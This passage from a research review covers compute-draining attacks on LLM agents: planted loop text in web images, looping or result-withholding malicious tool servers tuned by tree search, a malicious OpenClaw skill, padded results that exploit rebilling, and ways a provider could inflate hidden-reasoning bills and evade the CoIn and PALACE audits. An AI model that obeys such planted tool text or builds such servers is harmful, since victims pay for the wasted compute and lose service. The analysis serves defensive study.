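| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 → 33.8 million | 101.3 | 89 s → 925 s |

The headline factor of 142 is for MiniMax-M2, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens as MiniMax-M2 under attack. It used 33.8 million tokens in about 15 minutes, or more than 36,000 a second. No model writes that fast on one task, so nearly all of those tokens must have been input that the model reread on each call. If they were all input, the session would cost $135 at Claude Opus 5.5's full rate and about $7 at its discounted rate for stored input. The session without the attack would cost $1.34 at the full rate and 7 cents at the discounted rate.

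Single problems strongly affected these averages. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one of the seven problems, which was 971 times its normal amount and about half of its total. Several such runs produced no output and ended only because they exhausted their budgets. The limits were loose, at 1,000 turns per session and 20 chained tool calls per turn. Tighter limits would have given smaller factors and possibly more unfinished tasks.

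Lee and colleagues always installed all 14 attack tools together, and these made up nearly a quarter of Qwen-Code's tools, so the experiment can't show what one malicious tool would do. The tools were also not very subtle. Many of their results contain an order to make another call, which a person reading the log would spot even if the agent treats it as part of the work.

The token factor reached 14.6 in the general agent. Adding ordinary tools didn't weaken the attack. For GLM-4.7 on the programming tasks, the factor was 7.6 with the 14 attack tools alone and 14.6 with 100 ordinary tools added. Lee and colleagues suspect that the ordinary calls break up the repetition and make the loop harder to recognise. The extra tools may also contribute more directly if the agent sends the descriptions of all its tools with every call, since 100 more descriptions add tokens to each turn of the loop.

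To shorten the model's reasoning, the researchers blocked words that often begin a second thought, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15.4 times its normal tokens on the maths problems. The extra tokens came from the number of calls, which this filter doesn't limit.

### A browser agent that keeps reloading

Browser agents click, type and read web pages on a user's behalf. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, attacked four of them by leaving comments on a travel site they built for the purpose. The user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of the page. An outsider could do the same on any site that accepts comments, reviews or advertisements.

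One attack put an agent in an endless loop by planting text that led it to believe more content would appear if it kept refreshing the page. This gave the agent a stopping condition that was never met. The researchers placed the text inside an image and demonstrated the attack on OpenOperator, which takes in both screenshots and the page's underlying code. OpenOperator reloaded the page for several minutes and then crashed.

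OpenOperator almost certainly read the words in the picture from a screenshot, because page code doesn't contain text drawn in an image. Shapira and colleagues also list loops among the attacks that worked on OpenAI's Operator, which reads only screenshots, but they give no details or success rate.

The researchers measured success rates only on another agent, Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Denial-of-service attacks succeeded in 90–100% of trials. This category seems to include both text that makes an agent give up early and text that makes it loop, and the researchers don't report results for the loop separately. They didn't count tokens or steps, so the experiment shows that one image can disable an agent but not how much compute the loop uses. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

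The researchers found that text framed as help with the user's task worked better than an open command to ignore earlier instructions. The fitted LoopTrap texts had the same advantage. In both studies, the planted text gave the agent a reason to continue that made sense within the task.

### Which loops would a victim notice?

How a loop ends affects who notices it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the same 14 tools caused both quiet and obvious failures. On the science questions, most models kept between 90% and 102% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On the programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy, and on the maths problems, three lost more than 30 percentage points.

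Lee and colleagues attribute this to how much checking a task needs. A science question may take one verification step, so an agent can go through the loop and still return its answer. Code and maths need repeated checks, and a tool can send the agent back at each one. The agent then runs out of budget or spoils a correct solution during unnecessary revisions.

This seems to contradict the LoopTrap finding that checkable tasks resist better, but the attacks differ. A planted sentence has to compete with the model's own check of the result, whereas the looping tools are disguised as the check. Xu and colleagues also counted only steps, so a maths task could have lost accuracy in their test without running much longer.

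| Attack | What the attacker controls | Usual outcome | What a victim would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues) | Most effectively, the user's prompt | The task fails at the step limit | A missing result |
| Endless reloading (Shapira and colleagues) | A comment or image on a page | The agent crashes | A missing result |
| Looping tools on code and maths (Lee and colleagues) | Tool servers that the agent uses | Often a wrong answer or no output | A failed task and a large bill |
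| Looping tools on science questions (Lee and colleagues) | Tool servers that the agent uses | Usually an answer about as accurate as before | A delay and a larger bill |
| LoopTrap (Xu and colleagues) | Text that the agent reads, fitted to the question | An answer after two to four times as many steps | A delay and a larger bill |

A user notices a missing result at once and will probably complain or try again. Retrying on the same page could trigger the loop again, so compute use can multiply before anyone investigates. But a complaint gives the operator a reason to read the log, where the repeated calls show which page or tool caused them.

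When the task succeeds, the user's only sign of an attack is the delay. Few people know whether a research question should take an agent six steps or 24, and the extra searches can look like diligence. Extreme delays are easier to spot. MiniMax-M2 took about 38 minutes on coding problems that normally took 82 seconds, which a user would notice even if the code were correct.

In a monthly bill, the operator can easily miss a 3.6-fold increase in steps on some tasks. Tasks vary in length anyway, so the operator would have to compare similar tasks to find it. A step limit set for the longest legitimate task would still let an attack add many steps to short ones.

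An attacker who wants to run up costs may therefore do better with a modest loop. Suppose a task normally costs $0.10. A loop that multiplies the cost by 100 wastes $9.90, and the operator removes the source after the first complaint. A loop with LoopTrap's average factor of 3.57 wastes about $0.26 per task if cost grows in line with steps, so it wastes more in total after 39 tasks. A malicious tool server can also run up costs while still letting the agent finish, by withholding what the agent needs until it has made enough calls.

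## How can a malicious tool raise the bill while the task still succeeds?

An attacker who controls a tool can raise an agent's bill by getting the model to write more in each call, make more calls, or include more text from earlier calls in each new one. If the tool still delivers the right result, that result gives the user no reason to suspect an attack.

Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) combined longer calls with more calls in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Zhang and colleagues studied text that a host keeps paying for after the model has read it.

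### A server that holds back its result

An ordinary tool server might return a currency conversion after one call. Zhou and colleagues modified such servers so that they do the same computation but release the result late:

1. The agent calls the tool in the normal way.
2. The server replies that the work is in progress and asks for another call, with a long list of numbers included in the request.
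3. If the agent shortens the list, the server rejects it and asks again. The rejected call doesn't count towards the total.
4. After a set number of complete calls, the server returns what the honest version would have returned.

The attacker changes only text that the model reads, such as the description of the tool's inputs and the messages the tool returns. The tool keeps its name, interface and computation, so it still complies with MCP, and checking the final answer reveals nothing wrong. The requests in the altered text also look like part of the tool's procedure, and models routinely fill in whatever fields a tool requires.

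A token cap on each call doesn't stop this, because the attack spreads its output over several calls. The tests capped each call at 16,384 tokens and seem to have used six calls per task, since the researchers gave a rival attack six "to match our budget". Six full calls total 98,304 tokens. The models could hold at most 131,072 tokens of conversation, so the growth has a limit, although the paper calls it unbounded. If the host keeps everything, eight full-length calls reach that limit.

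The attacker's problem is to choose the server's text θ so as to

maximise E[output tokens], subject to Pr[task succeeds] ≥ p_min

where the average covers only questions for which the agent would have called this tool anyway. The attacker can't change the question, the agent or the model, and has to get the server installed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deceive an operator, act as an insider or imitate a known server.

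### Tuning the text by tree search

The researchers improved the server's text with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its trials on branches that have done well while still sampling the others. Each node in the tree is a complete version of the text, and each branch makes one small edit from a list of 16. Some edits encourage further calls, some encourage longer lists, and some improve the reply to a shortened list.

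Each trial runs an agent against one version and scores it as

r = α × m + β × m × l

where m is 1 if the agent made all the calls in order, l is 1 if its lists reached full length, and β is at least as large as α. With both weights at 0.5, an agent that makes every call with short lists scores 0.5, and one that also writes full lists scores 1. A single long call scores nothing, because m is then 0. The search therefore establishes the repeated calls before it works on their length. It saves successful versions as starting points for other models and tools.

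Most of the effect doesn't require the search. Averaged over all the tests, a hand-written version led to about 48,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 71,000 for the tuned versions. Tuning also raised the average success rate from 61% to 84%.

### Results on six models

Zhou and colleagues ran six models on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors. They used 261 tasks from ToolBench and about 200 from BFCL, two tool-use benchmarks, and kept only tasks that need a single tool. The table shows the average output tokens per task and the factors calculated from those counts.

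| Model | ToolBench, clean → attacked | Factor | BFCL, clean → attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 195 → 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 770 → 67,585 | 88 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100 | 389 → 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483 | 87 → 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333 | 157 → 68,464 | 436 |
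| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 950 → 90,298 | 95 |

Output passed 60,000 tokens under attack in 11 of the 12 settings. The headline 658-fold increase came from the other setting, Mistral Large on BFCL, where output reached only 57,255 tokens but the model normally needs just 87. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, up to 90,298 tokens, but had some of the smallest relative increases. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, the Mistral Large output would cost $1.15 and the Seed-32B output $1.81.

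Agents completed 84–100% of tasks with the honest server. Zhou and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 76–96% with the malicious one. It seems to measure completed tasks, because an OverThink decoy that lengthened Llama's output only from 260 tokens to 389 scored 99.6% on it. If so, the attack lowered completion in every setting, by 9 percentage points on average and by 19 at worst. Most users would still get their result, but an operator who tracks completion rates might notice the drop.

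The models wrote most of these tokens into tool calls, so this isn't an overthinking attack. Because the host has to pass each call to the server, the operator can read the long lists in a log and count them. With hidden reasoning, the operator sees only a total.

### Energy, memory and other users

Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. For Llama on ToolBench, it went from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159. Power draw only doubled, from 290 to 572 watts, so nearly all of the increase comes from the processors running longer. At 572 watts, using 3,159 watt-hours takes five and a half hours, far too long for one task of 82,000 tokens, so the figure presumably covers all 261 tasks, or about 12 watt-hours each.

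The attack also takes up memory. While a session runs, the serving software stores intermediate results for all of the session's text in a part of the processors' memory called the key-value cache. Peak use of this cache rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%, leaving less room for other customers' sessions.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on other customers by running ordinary work on the same machine. The speed of that work fell by half on average, and by 35–66% depending on the model and benchmark. On ToolBench with Seed-32B, it dropped from 4,001 tokens a second to 1,417. Anyone who generated that much text would slow other customers in the same way, but the attacker gets other people's agents to generate it.

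### What the simulator leaves out

These results come from a simulated agent. The tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data, and each task involved one tool and one question. The researchers also discarded tasks that an agent often answered without calling the tool. This setup isolates the effect of the server's text, but it can't show how an agent with other tools and other ways to get the result would respond. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in production.

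Their cost measure also counts only output, which they regard as the main expense. But the long lists stay in the conversation, and the model rereads them in every later call. If an agent writes a 12,000-token list in each of six calls and answers in a seventh, it writes 72,000 tokens of lists and rereads 12,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 252,000 tokens as input. At Claude Opus 5.5's full rates, the lists cost $1.44 to write and $1.01 to reread, so counting only output would miss about 40% of the bill.

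### Paying again for every earlier result

Without making the model write anything long, an attacker can exploit recursive rebilling, the repeated charge for old tool results, by padding the tool's result. Sending the padding costs the attacker almost nothing, and the host includes it in every later request.

Suppose the first call has P input tokens and every tool result adds T tokens. Ignoring everything else that lengthens the conversation, call i has an input of

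pᵢ = P + (i − 1) × T

because i − 1 results have already arrived. Adding up N calls gives

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls, but the second grows with its square. With P = 2,000, T = 3,000 and N = 20, the opening prompt accounts for 40,000 tokens. The host pays for the first tool result 19 times, the second 18 times, and so on down to once for the last, so the results account for 190 × 3,000 = 570,000 tokens. The total is 610,000 tokens, 305 times the first call.

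Tools that aren't malicious also cause rebilling. If results averaged 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the same 20 calls would process 97,000 tokens. Padding each result to ten times its length makes the session's input about six times as large, which is a fairer measure of the attack than the factor of 305.

In a long session, an attacker gains more by keeping the agent making calls than by padding each result. In the example, doubling the size of each result (T) raises the total from 610,000 tokens to 1.18 million, while doubling the number of calls (N) raises it to 2.42 million.

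### What the billing experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested rebilling on six families of models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. They ran 243 sessions totaling 1,533 turns, about six per session, so most were much shorter than the 20-call example. Every attacked session began with an ordinary request of 2 to 10 tokens, and the attacker controlled only what one remote tool endpoint returned.

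Seventy-eight of the 256 sessions could be priced using providers' listed rates. The table compares six styles of attack with ordinary sessions.

| What the tool's results do | Priced sessions | Median bill | Largest bill | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add padding and prompt another call | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 |
| The same, with changing format and length | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 |
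| Send the agent from tool to tool | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 |
| Start small and grow later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 |
| Prompt the model to write long replies | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 |
| Adjust their size to whether the agent continues | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 |
| Ordinary results, no attack | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |

The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary one, at $0.025. The median attacked session cost $0.72, about 50 times as much as the median ordinary one. Only nine ordinary sessions had a price, so they are weak evidence of how expensive a legitimate session can get. The plainest attack cost the victim the most, and the styles designed to escape notice cost less.

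### Why a factor of 14,293 means a bill of a few dollars

The peak factor of 14,293 is the ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call. The first call was small in these tests because the request had about ten words at most and there was no long document to read. If the first call had 100 input tokens, the whole session would have 1.4 million, which would cost about $5.70 at Claude Opus 5.5's full input price.

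If the same agent has 10,000 tokens of standing instructions and makes 20 calls with the same padded results, the total rises to about 1.6 million tokens and the bill to $6.50, but the factor falls to about 160 because the first call is now 100 times as large. The attack adds the same amount to the victim's bill in both cases.

Ordinary sessions also have high factors on this measure, as the medians for the plainest attack show.

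| Model | Ordinary session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 |

A factor of 1 means the session ended after one call. Llama's attacked sessions had a slightly lower factor than its ordinary ones because all nine ended within two turns. When the tool started with small results and enlarged them later, Llama kept going, and its average factor rose from 23 to 386. Across models and attack styles, the factor correlated strongly with the number of turns (0.79). When Zhang and colleagues cut off 44 attacked sessions after two to four turns, the gap between the most and least affected groups of models shrank from about 4-fold to 1.5-fold.

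The most closely matched test found much smaller effects on cost. In 40 sessions on two commercial services, every agent made exactly four tool calls, whether or not the tool was malicious. The plainest attack cost 25% more than an ordinary session on one service and 31% more on the other. The version that starts small cost 12% less on one service and about the same on the other, since four calls leave little time for the results to grow. The large cost multiples therefore depend on the attacker getting extra calls as well as padding the results.

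Another experiment measured the host's effect on cost. Agents worked through 12 tasks while the host either kept old tool results in full or replaced each with a short marker. On tasks that didn't need the old results, keeping them cost 22% more on one service and 36% more on the other. The median difference was about a hundredth of a cent per session. But a host can't drop all old results, because many tasks depend on them.

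### How discounts for stored input soften the effect

Many providers store the text that they have just processed and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. An agent's history is well suited to this, because each request normally repeats the whole of the previous one and adds something at the end. The first time a tool result enters the conversation, the host pays the full input price r_in, and later it pays the discounted price r_c. The session's input then costs

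r_in × [P + (N − 1)T] + r_c × [(N − 1)P + (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 × T]

At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, r_in is $4 per million tokens and r_c is $0.20. In the 20-call example, 59,000 tokens are new and 551,000 are repeats, so charging the repeats at r_c lowers the bill from $2.44 to about $0.35. The table applies both prices to sessions of different lengths and excludes output and any charge for storing the text.

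| Calls | Input tokens | Multiple of the first call | Bill without discount | Bill with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 20 | $0.16 | $0.06 |
| 10 | 155,000 | 78 | $0.62 | $0.14 |
| 20 | 610,000 | 305 | $2.44 | $0.35 |
| 40 | 2,420,000 | 1,210 | $9.68 | $0.94 |

The cost of the repeated text still grows with the square of the number of calls, but because that text is billed at a twentieth of the price, it costs more than the new text only after about 40 calls.

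The host gets this discount only when the provider recognises the repeated text, and providers differ widely in how often they do. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral charged a tenth of the normal rate for 58% of the input on its Small 4 model, which halved the bill. Groq, which hosts other firms' open models, offered half price but applied it to only 2% of the input on gpt-oss-120b, so the bill fell by less than 1%.

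A discount also doesn't help tell an attack from honest work, because ordinary sessions repeat their history and become cheaper too. In this test, the same four-call attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as ordinary ones after discounts.

### A malicious add-on in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of a withheld result outside the simulator, on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which give the agent written instructions for a kind of task. The malicious skill replaced one for looking things up and made the agent go through several rounds of supposed verification before releasing the answer.

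The tests used commercial models with real billing. In the latest version of the paper, the skill multiplied token use by 2 to 16 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models either wrote out the long lists token by token, wrote scripts to produce them, or reasoned at length by trial and error.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it shows how this happens. The user asked for the latest BBC headline. Dong and colleagues tried three settings, varying how many numbers each list had to contain and how many rounds the agent had to complete.

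| Setting | Output tokens | Total session context, tokens | Did the agent deliver the headline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest skill | 425 | 28,000 | Yes |
| 50 numbers, 2 rounds | 14,000 | 125,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 numbers, 3 rounds | 14,000 | 190,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 numbers, 5 rounds | 28,000 | 249,000 | No |

Dong and colleagues report factors of about 6, 7 and 9 for the three attacked settings. They say they calculated these from the total context, but that calculation gives 4.5 for the smallest setting, not 6. The table has one figure per setting, all for the same question, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

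In the smallest setting, two rounds of 50 numbers need only a few hundred tokens, yet output rose by more than 13,000 tokens. Most of the extra text must have come from something other than the lists, probably reasoning, retries and handling the extra steps.

Gemini made mistakes in its first two lists of 1,000 numbers, and the skill rejected both. On the third attempt, without being told to, the agent wrote a one-line script that produced the list and passed the result to the tool. Each list then needed about 30 tokens of output instead of roughly 1,000.

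The largest setting failed as a withheld-result attack but used the most tokens. After several rejections, the agent concluded that the skill's verification was faulty. It then tried the honest skill, searched the web, stopped stuck processes and retried the original service. The run took more than 11 minutes, compared with under two for the middle setting, and ended without a headline. An attacker who only wants to waste money could therefore try to make the task fail, although a user who gets no answer after 11 minutes is likely to investigate.

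### Why the factors are so much smaller

Three things separate a factor of 2 to 16 in OpenClaw from one of 66 to 658 in the simulator.

The OpenClaw attack used smaller requests. In the March tests, Dong and colleagues kept most settings low, with at most 2,000 numbers in a list, so that the requests would seem plausible. The simulator's highest factors came from a length setting of 15,000.

According to Dong and colleagues, the simulated agents could call only the malicious tool, so they had to write every number themselves. OpenClaw can also run programs, and a script produced the numbers using a few tokens. A script helps only if the filler is easy to compute. Zhou and colleagues note that other kinds of long content could have the same effect as number lists, and a script couldn't easily write, for example, a long original analysis. Neither team tested this.

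The last difference is in which tokens the researchers counted. Zhou and colleagues divide output tokens under attack by normal output tokens, and their agents normally wrote between 87 and 1,298 tokens per task. The March paper makes the same comparison with total context, and OpenClaw needed 28,000 tokens for one headline even with the honest skill. Counting only output, as the simulator study did, Gemini's factor would be about 33 in the two successful attacks and 66 in the failed one. That is close to the bottom of the simulator's range, so much of the apparent gap comes from the choice of denominator. The absolute amounts still differ, since the successful OpenClaw attacks used 14,000 output tokens, about a fifth of the simulator's average.

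How much of an attack users can see also depends on how they run OpenClaw. In a chat application such as Telegram, the agent displays every tool call, including the long lists, which an attentive user would find strange. The terminal shows only the agent's brief progress descriptions, and Dong and colleagues wrote the skill so that these look like a normal task with several stages. Scheduled jobs display nothing. OpenClaw users have already reported a misconfigured automation that used 5.7 million tokens overnight, with no attacker involved.

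## Can the payer check reasoning that it cannot see?

An operator who suspects that a tool is looping can read its calls in the log, but can't read hidden reasoning. The provider runs the model, counts the tokens and bills for them without showing the text. A customer who wants to know whether 7,000 reasoning tokens were necessary, or whether the model generated them at all, has to start from the provider's count.

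### What arrives with the reply

An API reply contains the answer and a usage record with token counts. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says this record includes the exact number of reasoning tokens, but OpenAI's help pages add that the details depend on the endpoint and the model.

Other interfaces give less information. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called Gemini 2.5 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The usage record listed 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning tokens, but the user could find that number only by subtraction. A Groq customer reported in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics* that the reply included the reasoning text but the usage record listed zero reasoning tokens.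 Both companies may have changed this since.

Account-level data is even less detailed. A commenter in *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, notes that OpenAI's usage exports combine each model's calls over a minute or more and omit request IDs. Operators who don't save a record of each reply can see that spending jumped, but not which request or web page caused it.

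### Three explanations for one number

A record of 7,000 reasoning tokens for a one-line answer could have several explanations. The question may have been hard. Without any attack, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 10,000 reasoning tokens on about a fifth of the maths problems that Wang and colleagues collected to study hidden token counts. A retrieved page may have contained a decoy problem, as in the OverThink tests. Or the provider may have reported more tokens than the model generated.

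Customers can test these explanations to some extent. They can repeat the request without the retrieved page. If the count falls sharply, the page is the likely cause, though a long, difficult page with no planted puzzle could have the same effect. They can also time the reply, because a count that implies an impossible speed must be wrong. But timing can't distinguish a hard question from a planted puzzle, since both take real time, and a dishonest provider could delay its replies to match an inflated count.

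### A bill that contradicted itself

In July 2026, customers caught a discrepancy within a usage record. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who runs chess games between language models described a call that returned a four-character move. The record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens. Output consists of the reasoning and the answer, so the two figures couldn't both be right. The developer later checked the timing. The call took 226 seconds, so producing 466,818 tokens would have required about 2,000 tokens a second. With the smaller figure, the call ran at about the same speed as the developer's other GPT-5.6 calls.

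The developer and a second user worked out a formula that fits the records. GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in chunks of about 512 tokens, and the output count seemed to add the running total of reasoning again after every chunk. For R reasoning tokens in k equal chunks, this gives

output tokens = answer + R + R × (k + 1)/2

The second user's call had 3,624 reasoning tokens, seven chunks and a four-token answer. The formula gives 18,124, exactly the number in the record. Because the number of chunks grows with the reasoning length, the surplus grows with the square of that length, much as recursive rebilling grows with the square of the number of calls.

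The formula also explains a separate complaint, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*. Its author paid about $250 for 16 million output tokens on one query, although the reasoning had stopped at the cap of 128,000. Those 128,000 tokens make 250 chunks, for which the formula gives 16.2 million.

The chess developer estimated that about $36 of a $320 bill was legitimate. OpenAI staff asked for request IDs and escalated the case but did not confirm a cause in the thread. The regularity of the error suggests an accounting bug, and a provider secretly overcharging customers would be unlikely to print the correct reasoning count next to the wrong total. If both figures had been wrong by the same amount, only the timing would have looked odd.

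### When the provider does the inflating

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, define token inflation as a provider adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. This incentive problem is separate from the attacks in earlier sections, where an outsider who plants a decoy doesn't receive the money and the provider may be honest.

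Sun and colleagues distinguish two forms of inflation. In naive inflation, the provider reports more tokens than the model generated. In adaptive inflation, it pads the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to produce, or adds a hidden instruction that makes the model reason at length. With the hidden instruction, the model does the extra work, so the count is accurate.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a provider could lengthen the visible answer. They tried five methods, ranging from a hidden instruction to fine-tuning, on four open models. Each method made replies at least 10.2 times as long on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points. With the hidden instruction, a language model judge rated 97% of the sampled replies as natural.

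### CoIn: a commitment to hidden text

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit in which the provider keeps the reasoning secret but commits to it in advance, so that it can't change its story later. A trusted third party runs the audit:

1. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each token and each block. The auditor chooses the embedding model. A token's embedding joined to its block's embedding forms the token's fingerprint.
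3. The provider runs each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if the input changes. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. It gives this final code, the root, to the auditor.
4. A user who doubts a bill picks some blocks at random, by default 30% of them. For a tenth of the tokens in each, the provider hands over the fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to recompute the root. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed something.
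5. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.
6. If the scores are too low, the user picks another block. If the audit runs out of blocks without passing, the auditor flags the provider, and the user can ask to see the original reasoning.

For the o4-mini call with 2,624 reasoning tokens described earlier, the provider would pad the tree to 4,096 entries and could prove any one entry with 12 codes.

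The hashes catch a provider that invents a token count, and the relevance scores are meant to catch filler. On reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the better version of the audit caught 94.7% of cases on average when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. The networks also wrongly rejected 12% of genuine blocks as irrelevant to the answer, and 17% because the tokens didn't seem to fit. An honest provider that fails the whole audit has to reveal its reasoning to clear itself. The method also works only if providers agree to take part.

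Planted content could make an honest provider fail the audit. In the OverThink example about the first animal on the Moon, the decoy added nearly three reasoning tokens for every normal one. Among other kinds of filler, Sun and colleagues tested reasoning copied from other questions, which the audit caught 93.1% of the time at a ratio of three to one. Reasoning about a planted puzzle is very similar to that filler. Sun and colleagues didn't test planted puzzles, though, and the relevance score might be higher if part of the reply depends on the puzzle.

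### PALACE: predicting the length

Wang and colleagues designed PALACE to avoid any exchange with the provider during an audit. It estimates how much reasoning a question should have needed:

1. The provider releases sample data containing questions, full reasoning and answers from its own models.
2. The auditor trains a small language model to read a question and its answer and predict the number of reasoning tokens. A prediction earns a reward of 1 − |predicted − true| / true, with a minimum of zero, so a guess of 1,500 for a true count of 2,000 earns 0.75.
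3. The auditor trains a separate add-on for each field, such as maths or medicine, and a classifier that picks the right add-on for a new question.
4. When a bill arrives, the program compares the reported count with its prediction and flags large gaps. Many flags, or a large gap in the total, suggest inflation.

Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 33% of the true number. The best models were correct on 88% of general questions, 64% of maths problems, 65% of coding tasks and 60% of medical questions. The general questions were easier to predict because their reasoning lengths varied less. About three-fifths of them needed between 500 and 1,100 tokens, so a program that always guessed 800 would have been right about half the time.

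PALACE's errors partly cancel over many requests. For one of the auditing models, the total was off by about 5% on general questions and 17% on medical ones. It is therefore better suited to checking a month's bill than a single charge. A provider could still hide a small, steady surcharge within those margins.

### How a dishonest provider passes the audit

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked both audits and a third. They argue that each audit checks a stand-in for the token count, using evidence that the provider supplies or influences. CoIn, for example, commits a provider to the text it submitted but can't show that the model wrote that text while answering. The provider can also run the scoring networks itself and submit only text that will pass.

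The third audit, by Velasco and colleagues, covers services that show their reasoning. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so even a customer who can read the reasoning can't be certain of the token count. The audit looks for a pattern of over-reporting across many replies.

| Audit | How the provider evades it | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Submits the real reasoning several times over | 1,469% |
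| CoIn with a check for exact duplicates | Submits slightly altered copies of the best-scoring block | 985% |
| PALACE | Rewrites the answer at greater length, which raises the prediction | 30% |
| PALACE, trained on the provider's data | Plants a phrase in that data that the auditor's model learns to associate with long reasoning | 247% |
| Audit of visible reasoning | Over-reports every tenth reply and slightly under-reports the rest | 51% |

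The PALACE figures measure how much the prediction rose, which is roughly how much more the provider could bill without looking more suspicious.

Inflation of 1,469% turns an accurate $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. That figure depends on literal repetition, which a simple check would catch, but the second row shows that small alterations restore much of the gain. Hoque and colleagues tested only traces of two to seven blocks, at most about 1,800 tokens, and found that short traces generally allowed larger relative inflation.

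The attack on visible reasoning is less convincing. It adds 10,000 tokens to every tenth reply, but the reported totals imply that an honest reply averaged about 1,900 tokens, or under 8,000 characters at the usual rate of roughly four characters per token in English. A customer could see without any statistics that the provider was claiming more tokens than the text has characters. Chen and colleagues found that the longest plausible way of splitting a text into tokens raised the count by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

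In tests by Hoque and colleagues, having the auditor pick the scoring network after the provider has committed cut the share of fabricated blocks that pass from 73% to at most 28%. A stronger option is to count tokens inside a part of the processor that the provider can't tamper with, which then signs a receipt. But with hidden reasoning, the provider could still feed filler into the counter and get a valid receipt.

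The receipt would therefore have to cover the model's computation as well as the count. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes mathematical proofs that would show, without revealing the model, that a service ran it correctly. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes receipts that tie the model, the usage and the charge to the same request. Hoque and colleagues didn't build such a system and regard its cost at scale as an open problem.

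### Evidence about real providers

The studies of CoIn, PALACE and the attacks on them used public collections of reasoning from open models. They show that a provider could overcharge and that current audits might miss it, but they don't accuse any company of doing so.

Chen and colleagues tested 15 real services and flagged 7. Their audit sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer reply. A service that already lengthens its replies in secret has little room to lengthen them further, so a small increase is suspicious. On the open models, the audit caught 85.1% of cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest ones. At that rate, auditing 15 honest services would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance doesn't explain the seven flags.

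The flags still don't prove intent to overcharge, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed step that lengthens replies, even one meant to improve quality. Their false-alarm rate comes from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and may not hold for larger commercial ones. The method assumes that customers can see all the output and that the counts are accurate, so it can't be used to audit hidden reasoning.

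### An accurate count of wasted work

These attacks can succeed even when the bill is correct. For the OverThink questions, a perfect receipt would show that o1 really generated about 7,150 reasoning tokens instead of its usual 570. Hoque and colleagues exclude such cases, which they call honest over-reasoning, because they regard them as a question of efficiency, not billing honesty.

A receipt would rule out a false report, and a length prediction could then help distinguish a hard question from a planted puzzle. A margin of 33% is too wide to catch a small surcharge, but a 13-fold increase is far outside it. If the auditor's model saw only the user's question and the answer, without the retrieved page, a verified count far above its prediction would suggest that something on the page had lengthened the reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't test PALACE on planted content, and it would probably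 miss weak attacks, such as the decoy that added 160 to 330 tokens to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the MuSR stories.

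## Do filters, token caps and spending limits stop these attacks?

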